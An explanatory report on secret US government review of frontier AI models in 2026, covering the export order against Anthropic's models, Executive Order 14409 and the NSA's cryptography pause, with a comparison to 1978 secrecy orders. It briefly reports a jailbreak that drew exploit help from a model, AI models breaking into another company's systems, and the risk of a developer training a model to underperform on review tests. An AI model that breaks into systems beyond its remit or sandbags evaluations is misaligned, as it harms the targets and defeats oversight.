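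Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, including one of its own small models and a Chinese one, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic did not confirm or deny in either statement that officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5.

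If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get whatever the order kept from them by using other models still on the market. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic also assessed what this jailbreak had revealed, while officials may have feared what the next one would reveal. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

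### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

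On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's public list of these commitments includes earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Some of the commitments continued existing work.

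Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of what it promised but not the department's demands, so another company that receives such a letter can't tell whether the classifier, the extra access or something else persuaded officials to lift the controls. Rozenshtein suggests that the government wanted a quick end too, because a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

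### How a private letter can take a product off the market

Exporters can normally look up whether they need a licence, because the Commerce Department publishes its control lists and rules. But the department can also impose a licence requirement through an unpublished "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that export law allows this for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Broader public rules often follow.

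The department published neither the letter nor its legal basis, so Rozenshtein and Just Security had to infer that it had used this power against Anthropic. Such letters usually cover a specific kind of trade with specific buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world. The public argument was about hacking, so if the department relied on the provision for weapons of mass destruction, it would have to explain how finding software flaws contributes to such weapons.

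The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as having exported it to Canada. AI companies employ many people in her position. Rozenshtein warns that a control on Anthropic's models could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government and make foreign experts harder to recruit.

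### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer travels. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| What the government might control | Who would lose access | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Mainly the company's foreign employees | Strong, because the weights are themselves technology |
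| Certain dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because an answer can contain information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because using American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export |

According to Anthropic, the June letter covered any use of the running model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law didn't cover remote use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what existing law covers, so the vote isn't conclusive.

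There is a real security reason to want control over remote use, because a foreign military doesn't need a model's weights if it can get what it wants by prompting the model. A separate article in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who has an American model write code for a missile guidance system. The Commerce Department could argue that it had to block every foreigner because Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop such requests. That argument depends on how good the filters were, which was the point in dispute.

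According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation".

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

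Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, and section 3 describes a different way of dealing with powerful models:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for testing how well AI models carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyberdefense agency and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
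3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies, and may give it access for up to 30 days.
4. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

Under the order, the 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. A company could give the government a model on March 1, its partners on March 31 and everyone else in May.

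Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the administration's later conduct a stark contradiction of that clause. The conduct does not necessarily violate the clause, which limits only section 3. Another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't sue the government for violating the clause.

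Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on a concern in the AI industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Less than a month later, Sacks was defending an order that had taken a model off the market.

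### How voluntary is the review?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best public evidence of how the government reviews models without a formal order. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was giving the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements, along with a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI launched the model the next day.

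As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the export order works as an implicit threat to every other company, which makes the program voluntary in name only. The sequence of events fits that argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI agreed because it shared the government's concern about the model or wanted good relations with a large customer. The public record doesn't show that any official threatened OpenAI.

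Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). So officials were reviewing models case by case before the framework existed.

### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. An unnamed White House official told Axios that discussions with companies were under way but would not describe the framework's contents. The official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order makes the benchmarking classified but not the framework. The order does not require the framework to be published, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI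 framework under wraps* (2026) reports the decision not to release it, citing three unnamed sources.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published |
| Tests of models' cyber skills | Classified under the order |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified, according to Axios |
| Framework for early review | Unclassified but unpublished |
| Letter to Anthropic | Unpublished; known mainly from Anthropic |
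| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Published, except for a classified annex |

Whether a document is classified affects how easily outsiders can get it. The White House could publish an unclassified framework without declassifying anything, and an agency couldn't use FOIA's exemption for classified records to withhold it. Other exemptions may still apply, and the administration has refused to release key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

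### Who saw the framework and what it reportedly contains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August 1 deadline. On August 4 the White House went through the document with a larger group, which Forlini's unnamed sources said included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) also names Google, and quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they have had to rely largely on memory.

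Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review each model, and they asked companies to submit versions nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

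Those limits could matter for safety. AI companies often use new models internally for months before selling them, and Nolan notes that earlier governance proposals tended to overlook this stage. If the limits apply to the developer's own staff, as she thinks they do, the review would restrict some of that internal use, but only near the end of development, after much of it had taken place.

The reported definition also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, which does not appear in the text of the order. Under this exemption, an open model with dangerous cyber skills would not be reviewed, even though nobody can withdraw it after release. The reason may be that a voluntary American review could do little about the Chinese companies that release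 many of the most capable open models, but that doesn't explain why American open models are exempt.

The framework reportedly includes no process for companies to tell the public about incidents a model causes before its release. The omission drew attention because of breaches that companies had already disclosed. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, at least one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches by its own models.

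### Public test results and Memorandum 11

CAISI had been the government's main source of public information about what AI models can do. It tests models before release under agreements with their developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has also published comparisons of Chinese and American models.

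On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. *CAISI Letter* (2026), a letter to the administration posted by Senator Budd's office, cites the *Journal* article and defends the center's public work, including its research on security weaknesses in Chinese models.

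Under the reported pause, the center could still test models and brief officials, but it would stop publishing results that outsiders could compare with a company's claims. The Fable 5 dispute shows why this is a loss, since the public heard about the center's judgment of the safeguards from the company whose product its researchers had tested.

NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump issued on June 5, reveals more about policy than about results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees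 both June documents as a shift toward caution after the administration had given companies more freedom.

Anyone can read the standards that military and intelligence AI is supposed to meet, but checking whether a particular system meets them requires test results and records of use, many of which agencies can classify. For example, the public can read a ban on unlawful surveillance but normally couldn't see a list of the surveillance programs that use AI.

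### The report of rejected models

The broadest claim about secret review comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a December 6 Axios article mostly about the administration's request that AI companies pause some cryptography research. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

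VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, doesn't name the models, the companies or the dates. He doesn't attribute the claim to anyone, even an unnamed official, and says only that he had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco. Companies need no licence, so it is unclear what rejection means. Officials might have asked for stronger safeguards, advised a company to wait, or threatened it with an export letter. Some of the models may be ones the public already knew about, since Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 would make three.

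On December 8 the NSA told Axios in a statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying it works with the companies to protect their research from foreign spies. The denial conflicts with VandeHei's report that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models, although officials could delay a single model and still say they aren't slowing technology overall. The published statement doesn't mention rejected models, and VandeHei had attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole. His claim about rejections is plausible after what happened to GPT-5.6, but for now his report is the only source for it.

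### Is the secrecy justified?

Publishing the benchmarks would help attackers, who could learn which skills the government fears most and which models have them. It could also spoil the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Even *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, accepts that some technical detail should be classified. Secrecy also made some sense in the first days of the Fable 5 dispute, when a detailed public explanation would have revealed the jailbreak before Anthropic had blocked it.

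These reasons apply much less to the framework. Attackers gain little from knowing how a company asks for a review or which officials make the decision. A general description of the threshold may not help them much either, since AI companies already advertise their models' hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. The administration has not publicly explained why it can't do this. Forlini could not establish whether its reasons were national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

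The other main defense is that the review is not binding. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the May version, called it about as modest as a federal response could be. They thought its drawbacks were acceptable because, without an agreed process, officials would still seek access to models privately, on terms that changed from case to case. A framework that companies have read is better than that, but outsiders can't hold officials to terms that only the participants have seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

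No outside body routinely checks these decisions. Congress did not create the review, the executive order provides no appeal, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason not to sue. In August Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. The NSA has unusual expertise in hacking and code-breaking, which civilian agencies would struggle to match. That is a good reason for it to run the tests, but not for it to decide in secret which models count as dangerous.

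Large companies have an advantage under this arrangement because three of them commented on the draft and a few more have read the result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left out open-source developers. Smaller companies told Fortune they worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. But companies outside the review avoid a delay of up to 30 days and restrictions on their staff, which could help them catch up. The net effect will depend on whether banks, hospitals and agencies start to treat the review as a mark of quality.

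The most serious worry is that the government will favor some companies over others, and its treatment of Anthropic gives grounds for it. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both actions in March, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities.

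Some evidence also suggests that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic. The report that alarmed them came from Amazon, an investor in the company. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the Pentagon, to limit its own new model. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, but it had come to the government before launching, and Sacks says Anthropic had refused a request.

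An administration could also abuse its choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines one that quietly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this, and the order describes early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure. But the government has not published the list of partners or the criteria for choosing them, so a party that was denied access would have trouble finding out. Secret criteria also make it harder for officials to show that they acted in good faith. If they hold back one company's model for a sound technical reason and approve a competitor's, they can't show the first company that they applied the same standard to both.

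## How has the NSA dealt with private cryptography research, in 1978 and in 2026?

In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two private inventions in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Officials lifted both orders within the year, and the agency later relied on researchers to voluntarily show it their papers. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked the leading AI companies to pause some of their cryptography research, without any publicly known legal order.

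A published discovery in this field can help the agency break foreign codes but make American ones harder to protect, or the reverse.

### The warning letter of 1977

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods, and in 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included several important papers on them. Before the symposium, the IEEE received a letter warning that the presentations might expose it and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the letter came from Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member who gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

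The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government did nothing. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director at the time of the later disputes, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Because of the letter, though, faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure the universities would back them legally.

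### Davida, Nicolai and the secrecy orders

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that its professor George Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order that barred him from disclosing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office didn't say why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal.

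Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases led to protests that the press reported widely. Officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

Davida and Nicolai had more reason to object than most recipients of secrecy orders, because Davida wanted to publish and Nicolai had a product to sell. They could also complain about the orders without describing the inventions, so the government had to defend its actions in public while the inventions were still secret.

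### Pressure through research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research before there were any results to keep secret. In 1977 two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The NSF agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals in cryptography, but said it would not accept objections without reasons.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead.

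The foundation funded both, but with conditions. Adleman had to report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Wallerstein reports that Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides negotiated different terms.

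### Inman's call for controls and the Study Group

In a speech in January 1979, Inman said he was concerned that the government had too little power over private cryptography. Officials feared that open research would give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break and alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It might also expose American codes, which stay in service for a long time. In 1982 the NSA was working on equipment it expected to use through 2030, so one published insight could shorten the life of machines that would take years to replace.

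There was also a security argument against secrecy. American businesses were starting to depend on electronic communications, and criminals or foreign agents could manipulate their data. Companies needed strong encryption to prevent this, and too much secrecy would slow its development.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. They rejected this partly because none of them had sought a security clearance for the work, so they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

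The group recommended a voluntary trial instead:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
2. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. Authors and publishers could ignore the process or reject its advice.

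Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and found security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were "resolved to the satisfaction of all parties" but doesn't describe what changed in either paper. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so 46 was a substantial share. The figure excludes papers that authors chose not to submit, and the agency might have liked those least.

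The NSA was not entirely satisfied with the review system. It disliked reviewing papers that had already been submitted to a journal, and it worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might get past the system and do serious damage. It expected the danger to grow as private companies took more interest in cryptography.

Davida's fear did not come true. Congress never made the review compulsory. The group had designed the scheme for a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and it appears to have faded as the field outgrew them. Cryptographers now routinely publish without asking the NSA. The government kept trying to control encryption software through export rules, which Daniel Bernstein challenged in court in the 1990s. Starting in the mid-1990s, the NSA moved from delaying private encryption to helping with it, according to *NSA's Efforts to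 Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

### What the AI companies told the government in 2026

The 2026 episode began in the summer, when at least three AI companies started telling the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. VandeHei reports that these were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

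Anthropic made an important finding in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by AIAIAI.FYI (2026). The NSA had said publicly in August that it wanted access to all commercial AI models (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026), but the companies still had to tell it what their own researchers were doing with them.

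The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The *New York Times* broke the news on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also asked each company to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA.

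A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too and that its cryptography research had almost stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. The news outlet The Information reported that he warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

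Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed the request. Three news organizations have reported it, but all relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The NSA probably did ask for something like this, but it is less certain how much research stopped. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic published four papers on a different area of cryptography on November 30, during its reported pause, so either the pause did not cover that area or it let the company publish work it had already finished.

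### The public warning and the joint statement

On December 2 the NSA (2026) told the owners and operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use.

The NSA called these discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, because the NSA addressed its own notice to people who guard secrets that have to last for decades. For them, a weakness that nobody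 can exploit this year is still serious.

Officials did not name the affected methods, which made it harder for the public to know how to respond to the warning. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Google and the software organization Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. On December 3 the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, not Anthropic's recent papers, had prompted the warning. It also reported that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects much online banking and email.

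Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement, posted on both their websites, that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the federal post-quantum standards. They also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

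The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had moved up the deadline for replacing their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did not mention a pause. They defended testing models for these abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

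### Proposed rules and the NSA's denial

The voluntary arrangement may not last. On December 7 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering broader restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. Under the proposals, people in the industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

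It isn't obvious what law would support such rules. The executive can't classify a company's own research just because it is dangerous, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. Export controls are a more likely basis, since the Commerce Department has used them to restrict cryptography. But they would not readily justify a general clearance requirement for American researchers. The NSA could also write the rules into contracts or access agreements, which companies would formally be free to refuse.

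On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described the denial as a response to the reports about the pause. Code-breaking research is only a small part of AI, so the denial could be true even if the agency made the request.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had been more forthcoming on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case, so he was not endorsing government control over AI research in general.

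### Would a pause help?

In Fortune on December 4, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, even though the two companies had reportedly just agreed to slow down.

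The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also warned that controls would harm national security.

The timing supports them to some extent. If OpenAI did reach much of Anthropic's result within weeks, other companies with comparable models could probably do the same. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is a large part of that lead. But a company 90 days behind in general ability won't necessarily find the same weakness 90 days later, because it might never look for it or might find it first.

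There is also a good case for a short pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research, and China can't steal a method that nobody has developed. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and until that is done, turning a theoretical weakness into a practical attack mainly creates something dangerous to guard. Goldwasser's argument is much stronger for research that checks whether the replacement methods are sound, because everyone will soon depend on them. A pause that covered both kinds of research could leave a flaw in the new standards for someone else to find.

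Her distinction between disclosure and research also explains why the companies could agree to keep details secret while opposing a slowdown. A team can withhold a working method for a year and spend that year looking for related problems. People who must replace their encryption mostly need to know what to replace and how soon, and the government can tell them that without publishing an attack.

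The NSA both secures communications and breaks codes, so if it saw findings first, as it has requested, it might warn the public about a weakness or keep it for its own code-breaking. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* notes that in the 2000s the agency promoted an American cryptographic algorithm that its own eavesdroppers could defeat. In 2026 it acted more openly and told people to abandon vulnerable methods, a warning that came sooner than even the companies had expected. A first-look rule would let the agency decide each time whether to warn the public, and outsiders might never learn of the findings it kept to itself.

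### The two episodes compared

The NSA used two different methods in the earlier episode, so they have separate columns.

| | Secrecy orders, 1978 | Voluntary review, early 1980s | Pause request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or request? | Legal order with criminal penalties | Request under a published procedure | Reported request; no known legal order |
| Who knew? | The inventors and officials, until the protests | Authors and the NSA knew about each paper; everyone could know about the scheme | Officials and some staff at three companies |
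| How long did the secret hold? | The orders lasted about two months for Davida and until October for Nicolai | Probably not long in most cases, since the NSA objected to only two of about 46 papers | Weeks for the reported request, and months for the talks; the methods are still secret |
| What was the public told? | That the orders existed, once the inventors protested | How the review worked | That some cryptography is weak, but not which methods or how |
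| Could people refuse? | Not lawfully | Yes | Apparently, but at an unknown cost |

The NSA also wanted to keep different things secret in the two cases. In 1978 it was mainly trying to keep strong encryption from spreading, while Davida and Nicolai wanted to publish or sell theirs. In 2026 it wanted to stop people from learning how to break encryption that the public already uses. The companies had good reasons of their own to agree, because they rely on the same encryption and would be blamed if their research helped criminals.

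### What this suggests about voluntary secrecy

Secrecy lasted longer when the people keeping it thought it made sense. The 1978 orders did not last a year, despite the threat of prison, but AI companies that had brought their findings to the government kept them quiet for weeks or months while working toward a public warning. A request with no planned end, or one that hid a weakness the public needed to fix, would probably have met more resistance. Even this request frustrated researchers at the companies, according to Reuters' sources.

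Voluntary secrecy is harder to check than a legal order. Davida could protest the Patent Office's letter, and Congress could amend the statute behind it. The Study Group wrote down its procedure and let authors appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. The 2026 request has no published text, time limit or appeal, so outsiders don't know whom a company can ask for a review if it thinks the NSA is wrong about a finding.

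A professor in 1982 could decline to send the NSA a paper and lose very little, but the three AI companies had more at stake. A private export letter had already taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and all three companies want good relations with the government. Nobody has reported that the NSA threatened them over cryptography, and they may well have agreed with the agency. But in that position, neither the companies nor the agency can easily show that the companies consented freely.

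These episodes are a poor guide to how often such secrecy succeeds, because the public wouldn't know about any request that worked perfectly. The 2026 case had been public for only days when the NSA issued its denial, and its main facts still depend on unnamed sources. It may be years before anyone can say whether the pause kept the method from a foreign government, or whether that government had already found it.

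Cryptography is also unusually well suited to this approach. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the Study Group's solution might not suit other sciences, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, problem papers were rare, and the NSA was expert enough to recognize them. Of these conditions, only the NSA's expertise clearly holds for AI research on code-breaking. For AI research in general, the government would have to judge far more papers on subjects it knows less well.

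## Can the government keep lawsuits over AI out of court as state secrets?

The government can stop some lawsuits over AI by claiming they would expose state secrets, but it has to persuade a judge. No court is publicly known to have dismissed a case about AI on this ground, although one suit over identification software comes close. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about spies, aircraft, surveillance and secret prisons.

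Those cases apply two doctrines. Under the Totten bar, a court refuses to hear a case because its subject is secret. Under the far more common Reynolds privilege, the court excludes the secret evidence, and the case continues if it can proceed without it.

### Lawsuits over secret agreements

The Totten bar comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876), in which the estate of a Union spy sued for pay it said the government had promised him during the Civil War. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the government owed the money. The Court reasoned that both sides must have understood they could never talk about the contract, and that a trial would have made it public. In 2005 the Court applied the same rule to alleged Cold War spies who sued the CIA.

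For companies that build secret AI systems, the most relevant case is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and demanded $1.35 billion back from two companies. The companies said they were late because the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. No court could test that defense without exposing the technology, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. The Navy couldn't recover its money, and the companies couldn't collect damages. If an AI company missed a deadline on a classified model because an agency withheld data, the same rule could favor whichever side held the money when the dispute began.

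Someone harmed by a secret AI system usually has no agreement with the government, so the Totten bar shouldn't apply. But *The State Secrets Sidestep*, by Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, discusses a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court relied on *Totten* without such an agreement. The Court rejected a suit demanding an environmental study of a naval site that might store nuclear weapons, because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store them there. Scholars have called this use of *Totten* an anomaly, but the government could cite it against neighbors who demand a similar study of a data center with a secret military purpose.

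### How the Reynolds privilege works

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) began when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows on negligence. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and set out a procedure that courts still follow:

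1. The head of the department that controls the information considers the matter personally and makes a formal claim. A private company can't make the claim, so if a lawsuit between private parties threatens a secret, the government has to step in.
2. The judge decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look, which can mean reading it in private.
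3. If the judge accepts the claim, nobody can use the evidence, however important it is. The judge then decides whether the case can go on without it.

Under a Justice Department policy from 2009, the attorney general must also approve the claim after a committee has reviewed it.

Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which a successful claim ends the whole case:

- **The plaintiff can't prove the basic claim without the secret evidence.** In *Halkin v. Helms*, people whom the CIA had targeted couldn't show that the NSA had intercepted their messages.
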